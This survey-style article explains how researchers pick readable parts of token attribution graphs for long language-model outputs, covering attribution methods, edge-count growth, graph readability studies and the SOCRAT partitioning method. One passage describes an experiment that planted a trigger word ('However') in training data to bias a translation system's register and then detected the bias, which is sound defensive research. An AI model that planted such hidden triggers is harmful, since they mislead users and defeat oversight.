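# Choosing a readable part of a token-dependency graph to explain long language-model texts

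## How a dependency graph explains a model's output

A dependency graph explains a particular text that a language model produced. Its nodes are tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model reads and writes, and its weighted edges show how much each earlier token influenced a later one. People use these graphs to check whether an answer rests on the document they supplied, to trace an error to its origin or to find a bias in a translation. The graph of a long text is too large to read, so only some of its edges, tokens or groups can be shown. Choosing which ones to show is called selection, and researchers disagree about how to do it.

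Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017), in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, trained a deliberately mediocre dialogue system on about 14 million exchanges from film subtitles. It replied "I don't know" to the line "What do you mean it doesn't matter?" If each word and the question mark count as one token, the graph has a row of eight input tokens above a row of three output tokens, with an edge from every input token to every output token. Those 24 edges are few enough to read without selecting a part of the graph, and the thickness of each can show its weight. In the graph the researchers estimated, almost nothing except "What" and "you" influenced the reply. They took this to mean that the system had probably memorised a link between question words and stock replies, even though the reply looks like a sensible response to the whole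 question.

### Two kinds of graph

A language model writes one token at a time. At step t, it uses all the text so far to compute a probability, P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. In the answer "I don't know", for example, "know" depends on the question and on "I" and "don't", which the model has just written.

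A bipartite graph omits that second dependence because its edges run only from input tokens to output tokens. A directed graph over all tokens includes it. In the example, this adds three edges ("I" to "don't", "I" to "know" and "don't" to "know"), for a total of 27. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) build directed graphs whose edges point forward in time and end only at output tokens. The weights arriving at each output token are non-negative and sum to 1, so they can be read as shares. To achieve this, they set negative scores to zero, which discards the tokens that made the output less likely. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies a directed graph to models that reason about images as well as text.

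When a graph has edges between output tokens, one token's direct influence on another (along a single edge) can differ from its total influence (summed over all paths). In an invented example, "What" supplies 0.1 of the weight arriving at "know" and 0.6 of the weight arriving at "don't", while "don't" supplies 0.5 of the weight arriving at "know". The path from "What" to "know" through "don't" then carries 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, three times as much as the direct edge.

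### Where the edge weights come from

An attribution method is any procedure that scores each earlier token's influence on a chosen output. Applying it to every output token in turn produces the scores for the whole graph. Most methods belong to one of four families.

**Removing or replacing tokens.** *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines a set of tokens as influential if removing them would substantially change what the model generates. The simplest method deletes one token, runs the model again and records how far the probability of the original output falls, which requires one run per token. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) needs fewer runs because it deletes random subsets of the context, fits a linear model to the results and uses the coefficients as scores. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.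 Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola replace tokens instead of deleting them, using a neural network to generate variants of the input. For example, "Students said they looked forward to his class" becomes "Some students said they really went to his class". They run the system on each variant and fit one regression per output token, which uses the surviving input words to predict whether that token appears. This method needs access only to text, whereas *ContextCite* also needs the probability that the model assigns to its original response.

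An edge also means something different under each procedure. When the system writes a new reply to every variant, an edge from "What" to "know" includes influence that passed through "don't". When the researcher instead keeps the original reply fixed and measures the probability of each of its tokens, the edge includes only direct influence.

**Gradients.** A token enters the model as a vector, and the gradient measures how fast the model's score for an output token would change if that vector moved slightly. The score is usually the logit, the number the model computes for a candidate token before converting to probabilities. A method can measure the token's influence by the length of the gradient, or by multiplying the gradient by the vector (gradient × input). One backward pass through the network scores all earlier tokens at once. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close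 Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that a gradient explains how the logit would respond to a small change, not what produced the logit. Gradients are also noisy, so a variant called integrated gradients averages them along a path from a neutral input to the real one. Walker and Ewetz use 20 steps. All of these methods need the model's weights and enough memory for the backward pass.

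**Attention weights.** Current language models are transformers, networks in which many components called attention heads each assign a weight to every preceding token at each step, which sets how much the head draws on that token. The weights are computed whenever the model runs, so reading them takes almost no extra computation. Whether they explain anything has been disputed since *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), in which Jain and Wallace compared them with gradients and with the effect of leaving words out, and found that they often did not correlate with the gradient scores. In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith altered the attention weights of trained text classifiers and concluded that attention predicts importance only noisily. As *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) observes, this debate mostly concerned simple classifiers with a single attention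 mechanism, so it does not settle the question for transformers.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry found that attention heads in transformers differ a great deal. They gave the model Phi-3.5-mini a football report and asked for the length of Neil Rackers' shortest field goal. One head put high weight on "27", "21" and "25", the three distances in the answer, while two others put it on seemingly unrelated words. A plain average over heads can therefore be quite inaccurate. Their method uses removal experiments to learn how much weight to give each head, and performs about as well as methods that run many removals for every new text. Like gradients, it needs access to the model's internals.

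**Relevance propagation** starts from the logit and passes it back through the network layer by layer, giving each unit relevance in proportion to what it contributed in the forward pass. If a unit has 10 points of relevance and two units below it supplied 60% and 40% of its input, they receive 6 and 4 points. In the ideal case every layer has the same total, so the scores of the input tokens sum to the logit. Transformers multiply quantities together, which makes it less obvious how to divide the relevance. Earlier versions treated the attention weights as constants. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat et al., 2024) passes relevance to them too, using about as much compute as one backward pass, but the total is then no longer strictly conserved. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) raises the more basic objection that the rules AttnLRP applies to products can give different scores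 to two networks that compute the same function. Relevance propagation also needs full access to the model's weights and activations.

Most of these options are unavailable for a model that its owner sells through an interface. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that proprietary interfaces give no access to gradients or attention, and that removal methods, which work on any model, take too much computation to be practical for generated text.

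### Token graphs and feature graphs

The phrase "attribution graph" refers to several kinds of graph. Walker and Ewetz use it for a graph of tokens. In circuit tracing, it means a feature graph, whose nodes are internal features of the model at token positions. These features are recurring patterns of activation that an auxiliary network has learned to pick out. A token graph can show that "21" in the report influenced "21" in the answer, but not what the model computed in between, which a feature graph is meant to describe. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list the drawbacks of feature graphs in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*. Researchers must train an auxiliary network for each model, the analysis usually handles only short prompts, and reading the result takes expertise.

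Tan and colleagues therefore build something in between, a graph with one node for each token position at each layer of the model. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) defines its attribution graph the same way. Such a graph can have as many nodes as the number of tokens times the number of layers. One benchmark that Tan and colleagues study has inputs averaging 12,374 tokens. They delete weak nodes and edges while building the graph.

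### Faithful, plausible and sufficient

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. Someone looking for the cause of "I don't know" might underline "doesn't matter". That explanation is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the model's output actually depended on "What" and "you".

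Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot measure an explanation's faithfulness by judgement, because anyone who could judge it would already understand the model. They also argue that an explanation isn't shown to be faithful when it helps users perform better. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not accurately describe how the model works. Because every explanation simplifies, they expect none to be perfectly faithful, and they call for measuring how faithful an explanation is instead of labelling it faithful or unfaithful.

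Measurements also show that a method can do better on one of the two qualities and worse on the other. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) scored the words of film reviews by attention and by LIME, which perturbs the input and fits a simple model to the results. Attention agreed better with the passages that human annotators marked (0.417 against 0.280, where higher is better). But removing the words that LIME ranked highest reduced the classifier's confidence more, by 0.187 on average against 0.129 for attention.

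A subset of the text is sufficient if the model still produces the same output from that subset alone. In the football report, for example, the clauses about Rackers' field goals are sufficient if the model still answers "21 yards" when given only those clauses and the question. DeYoung and colleagues measure sufficiency by subtracting the probability of the original output given the subset from its probability given the full text. A result near zero indicates that the subset is sufficient.

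The deletion test removes the highest-ranked tokens and measures how far the probability of the original output falls. Suppose deleting "21" from the report lowers the probability of "21 yards" from 0.9 to 0.1. The token's high rank was then justified. If the probability had stayed at 0.9, either the rank was wrong or another passage supplied the same fact, and a single deletion can't show which. *ContextCite* reports the fall in log-probability after removing the k highest-scoring parts of the context. Walker and Ewetz remove prompt sentences cumulatively, starting with the highest-scoring, and measure the area under the resulting probability curve, where a smaller area means a more faithful ranking.

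### The selection problem

Let w(i, j) be the weight of the edge from token i to output token j, and let S be the set of edges shown to the reader. If the reader can take in at most B edges, selection means choosing up to B edges for S to minimize the loss, which is the total weight of the edges outside S. For example, if "What" and "you" together carry 0.8 of the weight arriving at "know" in a bipartite graph, showing only those two of its eight incoming edges loses the other 0.2. The same idea works for groups of tokens. A partition puts every token into exactly one group and removes the edges between groups, whose total weight is the cut. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola pose the problem as a search for the partition with the smallest cut.

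Lost weight is an indirect measure, because every error in the attribution method that supplied the weights carries over to it. One can instead define the loss by the model's behaviour, as log P(y | x) − log P(y | x_S), where x is the full context, x_S is the part kept and y is the original output. This loss comes closer to measuring what drove the output, but it requires another run of the model for every candidate selection.

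Either way, a small selection loses little only if the influence is concentrated, which it often is. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues counted the sentences whose removal changed the probability of a generated statement by a factor of two or more. In summaries and answers to questions, they found only a handful, even in long contexts. Influence is less concentrated in film reviews, because sentiment spreads over many words. When *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared attribution methods by masking their top-ranked tokens, every method except the paper's own did much worse on reviews.

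There are four main ways to choose which part of the graph to show. Splitting the graph shows the reader groups of input and output tokens with strong edges within each group and little edge weight between groups. Pruning keeps only the strongest edges, chosen by a rule such as a fixed weight threshold. A search for the smallest sufficient context looks for a subset of the context that explains one prediction, called a rationale, and tests it on the model instead of adding up edge weights. Using larger units (sentences or passages) as nodes leaves fewer edges to select from.

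## Why the graph becomes unreadable as texts grow

A dependency graph grows much faster than the text it describes, because its edges connect pairs of tokens. A bipartite graph with n input tokens and m output tokens has n × m edges. In a directed graph over all tokens, each output token also receives an edge from every output token before it. With a prompt of P tokens, the first output token receives P edges, the second receives P + 1, and so on. For an output of Y tokens, the total is

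PY + Y(Y − 1)/2.

A prompt of 8 tokens and an output of 8 therefore give 64 edges in the bipartite graph and 64 + 28 = 92 in the directed one. The directed graph grows as follows.

| Prompt tokens | Output tokens | Edges | Edges per token | Strongest 1% of edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 92 | 6 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 14,950 | 75 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 624,750 | 417 | 6,248 |
| 12,374 | 500 | 6,311,750 | 490 | 63,118 |

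The last row uses the average prompt length of the failures that Tan and colleagues collected from GAIA2, a benchmark in which a model carries out long tasks with simulated apps, and assumes a 500-token output. The text in that row is about 800 times as long as the text in the first row, but its graph has almost 69,000 times as many edges.

Nearly all of those edges start in the prompt. By contrast, a short prompt of 100 tokens with a long output of 10,000 gives about 51 million edges, and 98% of them run between output tokens.

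Keeping a fixed percentage of the edges doesn't keep long texts' graphs readable, because the number of edges kept still grows with the product of the two lengths. The strongest 1% of edges in the largest graph in the table is still about 63,000 edges, while 1% of the smallest graph is less than one edge. Reducing the largest graph to 100 edges would require keeping 0.0016% of them.

The number of edges rises again when every layer of the model has its own edges, as in the graphs that Tan and colleagues build. Each token position can influence itself and every later position in the next layer, so a text of 12,374 tokens has about 77 million edges between two neighbouring layers. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in their study, has 28 layers, so the graph for a single output token has about 2.1 billion edges.

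### Why the weak edges do not disappear

These counts would matter less if most of the weights were exactly zero. Influence is often concentrated in a few sentences, but the remaining edges usually have small but nonzero weights.

One reason is the way attention works. An attention head gives each earlier token a raw score e and converts the scores to weights with a function called softmax. The weight of token k is

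αₖ = exp(eₖ) / Σ exp(eₗ),

where the sum runs over all n tokens that the head can see. An exponential is never zero, so every visible token gets some weight. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that the weights also flatten as the text grows. Let δ be the gap between the highest and the lowest score. The numerator is at most the exponential of the highest score, and each of the n terms in the denominator is at least the exponential of the lowest. It follows that αₖ ≤ exp(δ)/n, and the same reasoning in reverse gives αₖ ≥ exp(−δ)/n. If δ stays within a fixed limit, every weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The paper shows that such a limit exists for any transformer of the standard design with a finite vocabulary, so given enough tokens every head must spread its attention out.

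How soon this happens depends on the head. On a source-code file of about 4,000 tokens, the average gap δ across Gemma 2B's heads was 5.69. A head with that gap must be diffuse at this length, because it can give no single token more than exp(5.69)/4,000, or about 7%, of its attention. The head with the largest gap, 14.78, can remain sharp at ordinary lengths, because the bound places no limit on it until the text passes 2.6 million tokens.

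Measurements of real models find that attention is roughly sparse, with most of the weight in a few places. But *SeerAttention* (2024) notes that those places and their number change with the input and the head, so nobody can decide in advance which edges to leave out. According to *SSA* (2025), softmax can also put almost all the weight on one token when the inputs contain a very large value, even if that token is irrelevant to the task.

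A model doesn't need all these weak connections to predict text well. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) took trained models and added a gate to every attention weight that either keeps the weight or sets it to exactly zero. They then continued training with a penalty on the number of open gates, while constraining the prediction error to stay close to its original level. Afterward, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention edges and the larger OLMo-7B used 0.44%, with errors slightly higher than before (for OLMo, the target was 2.29, compared with 2.25 originally).

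The effect is easiest to see in a toy model trained from scratch to add two-digit numbers. The ordinary version spread information about each digit over all positions. The sparse version attended to the two digits it had to add, and to the carry only when there was one.

This is good evidence that much of the density is redundant, but the approach helps only people who can retrain the model. Retraining also produces a different model, whose graph doesn't explain a text the original wrote. Even 0.44% of the 6.3 million edges in the table would be about 28,000.

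Estimation also adds small weights to the graph. If a method infers influence from a few dozen runs with random deletions, a token with no influence will rarely score exactly zero, because the other tokens deleted in the same runs also changed the probability. (Some regressions force small coefficients to zero, which is already a form of selection.) Larger graphs also contain more false edges. If noise lifts one in a thousand uninfluential edges above the display threshold, a graph of 92 edges will usually show no false edges, and a graph of 6.3 million will show about 6,300.

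The highest scores can be uninformative too. Attention heads tend to put a lot of weight on special tokens, such as the marker at the beginning of a text and those that open and close a message, regardless of content, an effect called an attention sink. Tan and colleagues found that special tokens often receive disproportionately large scores, and they leave these tokens out when scaling the scores of the others. Among the ordinary tokens, the ten with the highest scores held only 52% of the attribution on average, even with the most concentrated of the three methods they compared. Three of their four benchmarks have prompts that average fewer than 170 tokens, so this spread is not limited to very long texts.

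When the weights arriving at each output token sum to 1, the average edge weight is 0.125 with 8 earlier tokens and about 0.00008 with 12,374. A cut-off of 0.05 that suits a short text may therefore delete every edge into an output token that draws on many parts of a long one. When influence is concentrated in a few earlier tokens, the same cut-off can keep up to 20 edges per output token, or 10,000 edges for an output of 500 tokens.

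### How much of a graph people can read

Research on graph drawing gives some idea of how many edges a reader can cope with. Graphs are usually drawn as node-link diagrams, with points for nodes and lines for edges. The main alternative is a matrix, a table with a row and a column for every node and a mark in the cell for each edge. Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola (2004), in *A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations*, tested both on seven tasks, such as finding a node by name, finding a common neighbour of two nodes and finding a path between them. They used random graphs of 20, 50 and 100 nodes at three densities, with up to 3,600 edges. Above 20 nodes, people did better with the matrix on most tasks, but the node-link diagram was consistently better for finding paths.

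A later experiment measured how quickly path finding itself breaks down. Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, showed 22 people with a computer science background 42 node-link diagrams with 25 to 175 nodes and two, four or six edges per node. Participants had to find the shortest path between two highlighted nodes and report how many nodes lay on it, or answer "unsure". They were wrong or unsure more than half the time in graphs with

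- 100 or more nodes at two edges per node (200 edges),
- 75 or more nodes at four edges per node (300 edges),
- 50 or more nodes at six edges per node (300 edges).

At six edges per node and 75 nodes or more, their accuracy was about 17%, which is what random guessing would give.

The researchers also recorded brain activity and pupil size as signs of mental effort. Pupil size and most of the brain measures rose with task difficulty up to a point and then fell. The researchers suspect that participants had given up. At six edges per node, people also didn't spend more time on larger graphs, so giving readers a huge graph and plenty of time may achieve little.

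These limits depend on the test conditions. The participants couldn't click on anything, and all the graphs came from one random model. Okoe, Jianu and Kobourov (2017), in *Revisited Experimental Comparison of Node-Link and Matrix Representations*, got better results for node-link diagrams with a larger graph. They recruited 557 people online and gave them 14 tasks on a network of 258 cooking ingredients, with 1,090 edges between ingredients that recipes often combine. People could zoom, move nodes and highlight a node's edges. On questions about connections, people using the node-link diagram were more accurate than those using a matrix on five tasks and less accurate on two. On questions about groups of nodes, the two groups did about equally well, except on one task where the matrix was better.

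The network had only about four edges per node, and highlighting let people look at one node's connections at a time, so size alone doesn't make a diagram unreadable. But the experiment compared two interactive pictures, so it doesn't show that people can take in 1,090 edges at once.

There is little evidence on larger graphs. *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (2018), a survey of experiments on node-link diagrams, found that researchers rarely test the limits directly. Yoghourdjian and colleagues knew of a few studies with hundreds or thousands of nodes, but in all of them participants could filter or group the nodes, so only a small part of the graph was on the screen.

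### From abstract graphs to tokens

The experiments' findings apply most directly to the number of edges. A 14-token prompt and a 14-token output give a graph with only 28 nodes but 287 edges, about as many as in the graphs where Yoghourdjian's participants failed. Keeping the strongest 1% of the 6.3 million edges reduces the average to about five per token, which is within the range the experiments tested, but the graph can still have up to 12,874 tokens, compared with 50 or 75 nodes in the experiments.

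The choice of display also depends on the task. In a bipartite graph every path is a single edge, so there is no route to trace, and the results of Ghoniem and colleagues favour a matrix. Okoe and colleagues also cite an experiment in which matrices worked better for comparing graphs with weighted edges, which token graphs have. In a directed graph, however, a reader who wants to know how a word in the prompt influenced the end of an answer through its middle has to follow paths, the one task on which matrices did consistently worse. At one pixel per column, a matrix with 12,374 columns would also be more than six times as wide as a 1,920-pixel screen, with no space for the words.

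Token order can make a diagram harder to read. Graph-drawing programs usually place nodes where they make the picture clearest. *Improved Visual Saliency of Graph Clusters with Orderable Node-Link Layouts* explains that a common type of layout makes groups visible by pulling connected nodes together, and that a matrix shows groups only if its rows and columns are in a suitable order. But tokens must stay in the order of the text for the reader to be able to read them, so related passages that are far apart in a document stay far apart in the picture. Crossing lines are also hard to avoid. If all 64 edges of the 8-by-8 bipartite graph run between a row of input tokens and a row of output tokens, they cross 28 × 28 = 784 times, once for each combination of two input tokens and two output tokens. Drawing weak edges as faint lines makes the picture clearer only by hiding part of the graph, so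 it is also a way of selecting which part to show.

On the other hand, a text is easier to navigate than an abstract graph. All edges point forward, and a reader who wants to know where "21 yards" came from can look for the passage about field goals instead of tracing lines at random. The experiments with generated graphs couldn't measure this advantage, and the ingredient names in Okoe's network provide only part of it. But readers who search by meaning may settle on a plausible source and overlook the edge that mattered.

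A reader can also look at one output token at a time. Graph-drawing researchers call a node and its surroundings an ego network, and *Me! Me! Me! Me! A study and comparison of ego network representations* (Ehlers, Pahr and colleagues, 2024) compares a matrix with three node-link layouts for showing one. For a token, the simplest picture is a heatmap of the text, with each earlier word coloured by its weight. Tan and colleagues use such heatmaps, which need no lines. But an output of 500 tokens has 500 heatmaps, each covering more than 12,000 tokens of text, and none shows a path through the model's earlier output.

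No experiment has established how many edges of a token graph people can read, so the budget B is a judgement. For a static diagram in which the reader must trace paths, 200 edges is generous, because Yoghourdjian's participants failed more than half the time with about that many edges. For the 12,374-token example, a 200-edge diagram would show about one edge in 32,000.

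## The case for splitting the graph into groups

A graph with too many edges to read at once may still be readable in pieces. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that an explanation should grow with the text it explains but break down into "cognitive chunks", a term they take from Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. These chunks are basic units of explanation with a size limit set in advance. Each contains some input tokens and the output tokens they probably caused. The reader gets the chunks one at a time, most relevant first, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider especially useful for long inputs and outputs.

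The method SOCRAT (structured-output causal rationalizer) first estimates a bipartite graph by replacing input tokens, then divides that graph into groups.

### From a sentence to weighted edges

The variants of the input come from a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder turns a sentence into a range of nearby points in a space of numbers, and the decoder turns any point back into a sentence. Decoding several sampled points gives sentences close in meaning to the original. An ordinary autoencoder would probably fail here, because a small move in its space can produce a completely different sentence. A scaling factor sets how far the samples are from the original. For "Students said they looked forward to his class", a nearby sample decodes to "Students said they looked forward to his history". A more distant one decodes to "What having they: visit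 to his language?", and the system's reply to such a sentence may reveal little about how it handles the original.

The regression for each output token is logistic. If φ(x̃) is a list of ones and zeros recording which input tokens survive in the variant x̃, the model is

P(token j appears in the reply to x̃) = σ(θⱼ · φ(x̃)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The coefficient θᵢⱼ becomes the weight of the edge from input token i to output token j. With only 50 or 100 variants some coefficients are unreliable, for example when an input token hardly ever disappears. The regression is therefore Bayesian, meaning that it starts from a prior guess about the coefficients and returns a range for each one, θᵢⱼ ± θ̂ᵢⱼ, instead of a single number.

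### Choosing the groups

Let yᵢⱼ be 1 if input token i and output token j end up in different groups, and 0 if they share one. For a chosen number of groups K, SOCRAT looks for the partition that minimises the cut,

Σᵢ Σⱼ θᵢⱼ yᵢⱼ.

The number of input tokens in each group must fall between a set minimum and maximum, and so must the number of output tokens. Without a minimum, the best solution would be a useless one that puts every token into one group and leaves the others empty, since its cut is zero.

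Here is an invented graph with four input tokens (a to d) and four output tokens (p to s).

| | p | q | r | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| b | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| c | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| d | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The best division into two groups puts a and b with p and q, and c and d with r and s. The weight inside the groups is 3.0 + 2.8 = 5.8 out of a total of 6.6, so the cut is 0.8. The reader sees 8 of the 16 possible edges.

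Those eight are also the eight strongest edges in the table, so a rule that kept only the strongest would have shown the same ones. No partition can keep more weight than the same number of strongest edges. The argument for groups must therefore be that they're easier to read, since the reader learns that a and b belong with p and q, and that they cover the output more evenly. A partition puts every output token in a group, whereas the strongest edges may all point to a few output tokens.

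The weights are estimates, so the partition with the smallest cut on paper may not have the smallest cut in reality. SOCRAT deals with this by borrowing a robust version of the problem from Fan, Zheng and Pardalos, which adds a penalty to the cut:

max Σ θ̂ᵢⱼ yᵢⱼ, taken over any set of at most Γ edges.

The parameter Γ is the number of edges that may turn out to be as strong as the top of their range (a fractional Γ counts part of one more edge). Suppose one partition cuts edges with a total strength of 0.5, including one that could be stronger by 0.4. Another cuts edges with a total strength of 0.6, each of which could be stronger by only 0.05. With Γ = 0, the first partition is better because it cuts less. With Γ = 1, the second is better because its worst case is 0.65, compared with 0.9 for the first. A larger Γ protects against more errors but makes the optimisation harder.

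For a large K, SOCRAT shows only the most relevant groups. It scores a group by the weight of the edges that leave it, with a minus sign:

importance(k) = −Σ θᵢⱼ, over all edges with one end in group k and the other outside it.

The reasoning is that when a group has few strong edges to the rest of the graph, its tokens can be explained mostly by one another, so the group is more relevant to someone interpreting the output.

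### Experiments on words and sentences

The clearest test used the CMU pronunciation dictionary, a system whose workings the researchers already knew. It maps about 130,000 words to sequences of sounds, such as "boolean" to B UW0 L IY1 AH0 N. The researchers treated the dictionary as a black box, used similarly spelled words as variants, and aligned the letters and sounds of 100 entries by hand. The robust version of SOCRAT came close to a leading alignment system built for this kind of task. Its error rate was about ten percentage points higher than that of a version of the alignment system trained on the whole dictionary. This is good evidence that the method can recover known connections, although a dictionary is much simpler to explain than a language model.

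Translation had no correct answer to compare with. The researchers gave 100 variants of each English sentence to Microsoft's Azure translation service, a small neural translation system and a native German speaker. For "Students said they looked forward to his class", the three produced different translations, but the groups formed around the same two phrases in mostly the same way. The weights were higher for the human, which the researchers suggest may be because the human remembered the previous sentences while the machines started afresh each time. If so, some of the weight reflects the testing procedure rather than the translation itself.

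They could also inspect the neural system's attention weights. They grouped these with co-clustering, which sorts the rows and columns of a table into groups at the same time, and found roughly the same structure as in SOCRAT's graph. SOCRAT also traced a placeholder for an unknown word in the translation to "appeals" in the source. The attention weights of the film-subtitle dialogue system also agreed with SOCRAT's graph for its reply "I don't know". Agreement with attention is weaker evidence than agreement with the dictionary, because researchers dispute whether attention explains anything.

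In another experiment, the researchers planted a bias in a translation system and tried to find it with SOCRAT. They put "However" in front of the English translations of about 6,000 French sentences in the informal register, which uses "tu" for "you", for instance. They then trained the system on these pairs and a million others without that word. It translated "However, you might think this is good" as "Tu peux penser...", which looks unremarkable. SOCRAT's graph showed a strong connection from "However" to "tu" and "peux", and none from "you" to a second "tu" later in the sentence. Without "However", the system switched to the formal register, which confirmed the finding.

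They then tried Azure on English sentences that don't specify a person's gender. The service tended to use masculine French forms for doctors and professors and feminine ones for dancers and for people described as charming. The graphs had edges from "doctor" to the masculine "ce", and from "charming" to "danseuse", the feminine word for a dancer, that were too strong for grammar alone to explain.

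In both bias experiments, though, a few suspicious edges revealed the problem, and a reader could have found them without any groups. The dictionary test compares ways of grouping, but it scores them on individual letter-to-sound connections. None of the experiments measured whether people understand a graph better when it is split into groups. All the texts were single words or single sentences, with graphs that a patient reader could read in full.

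### Weaknesses of the partition

The importance score can't rank the groups when there are only two. Every edge that leaves one enters the other, so both lose the same weight. In the example above, each group scores −0.8.

With more groups, the score can rank the least interesting group first. Suppose the input and output in the example each end with a full stop, and the two full stops are connected only to each other, with weight 0.05. If K is 3 and every group must have at least one input and one output token, the full stops form the third group. No edges leave it, so its importance is 0, the highest possible with positive weights, while the other two groups each score −0.8. The score measures how isolated a group is, not how much it influenced the output. Ranking by the weight inside each group would put the full stops last (3.0, 2.8 and 0.05), but it would also favour groups simply for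 being large.

The paper is also slightly inconsistent about how it ranks the groups. By its formula, the most relevant group has the lowest cut, but in the translation experiment it describes the most relevant group, which contains the subject of the sentence, as the one "with the highest cut value". "Cut value" may be a loose name for the importance score, which is higher when the cut is lower. If there were only two groups, the formula would have ranked them equally.

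Logistic regression can also return negative coefficients, for input words that made an output word less likely. Cutting an edge with a negative coefficient lowers the objective's total as written, so minimizing it favors partitions that separate these input words from the output word they suppressed.

A more basic limit is that each token can belong to only one group, while many words influence several parts of an output. The name in a question may affect every sentence of the answer, and a noun can determine the forms of an article, an adjective and a verb that are far apart. If an input token has edges of 0.6 to output tokens in three different groups, the partition can keep only one of those edges, and two-thirds of the token's influence is lost. The edge from "doctor" to "ce" could be lost this way because it connects words with different roles in the sentence.

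The number of groups, K, is hard to choose for long texts. Dividing a bipartite graph with n input and m output tokens into K equal groups leaves nm/K edges in total, and nm/K² in each group. In the earlier example, a prompt of 12,374 tokens and an answer of 500 give about 6.2 million edges from input to output. With 20 groups, each still has about 15,500 edges, far too many for a chunk. With 500 groups, each has one output token, roughly 25 input tokens and about 25 edges. A group of that size is readable, but a budget of 200 edges covers only eight groups, and therefore eight of the 500 tokens in the answer. With more than 500 groups, some would have no output token to explain.

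Finding the partition can also take a lot of computation, because the problem is NP-complete and no known method solves every large case quickly. SOCRAT uses a commercial optimiser, with the problem written as a set of yes-or-no variables and constraints. An 8-by-8 graph with two groups needs 64 variables for the edges and 256 constraints to define them. The long example with 500 groups would need 6.2 million variables and about 6.2 billion constraints. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accepted slightly less exact solutions, which cut the solving time by orders of magnitude and hardly changed the results. They never reached their two-minute limit, but their graphs were small. Co-clustering is a faster approximation, but it ignores the uncertainty of the weights.

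Even a good partition can be hard to draw. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that keeping the tokens in text order makes the groups harder to see, so they sometimes add a heatmap with rows and columns rearranged by group.

### Letting the weights decide how many groups there are

Network researchers have a standard alternative to fixing K in advance. Instead of asking for the smallest cut, community detection looks for groups with more weight inside them than chance would produce. Newman and Girvan's measure of this is called modularity:

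Q = Σ [W_c/W − (D_c/2W)²], summed over the groups c.

W is the total weight of the graph, W_c is the weight inside group c, and D_c is the sum of the edge weights of all the tokens in that group. The squared term is the share of the weight expected inside the group if the edges were shuffled at random while each token kept its total edge weight.

For the 4-by-4 example, putting all the tokens in one group gives Q = 0. The two groups found earlier give 0.38, and four groups of one input and one output token each (a with p, b with q and so on) give 0.26. Maximizing modularity therefore gives two groups without the number having to be specified in advance.

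Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023), in *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, applied this idea to models that classify pairs of texts. One task was fact checking, where the model decides whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. Their graph is bipartite, but both sides belong to the input. Its edges connect claim tokens to evidence tokens, with weights from a single attention head. They use the Louvain algorithm, which starts with every token in its own group and moves tokens between groups as long as modularity rises. It then treats each group as one node and repeats. Within each group, neighbouring tokens form a span, and every claim span is paired with every evidence span. A typical pair would be "the most populous county in the USA" and "Los Angeles County".

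The classifiers were right significantly more often when given only the three top-ranked pairs than when given phrases chosen partly or wholly at random. But the random phrases did much better in the deletion test. The groups often contained enough to reproduce the prediction, but not everything it depended on. Ray Choudhury and colleagues call their success "modest" and add that some spans begin or end in the middle of a phrase.

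*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) reached a similar conclusion in a broader comparison of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of spans, using two datasets and the older language models BERT and BART. Each kind of explanation had the same number of distinct tokens, so longer spans had no advantage. Span pairs did better on sufficiency, but single tokens did better in the deletion test. Span pairs were also the most useful for predicting the model's answers, but the predictor was another neural network, so this doesn't show that people would benefit.

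The span pairs also agreed more closely than token pairs with human annotations of how parts of the two texts relate. Sun's thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), describes a trade-off between this agreement and performance in the deletion test. Coherent phrases look more like the reasons a person would give, so grouping may make an explanation more plausible without making it more faithful.

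Groups can at least reduce the need for a cut-off. In *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024) used all three kinds of explanation to help a model describe its reasoning in words. They had to choose a top percentage of the tokens and of the token pairs, but grouping produced so few spans that they could use them all. Their inputs were short too.

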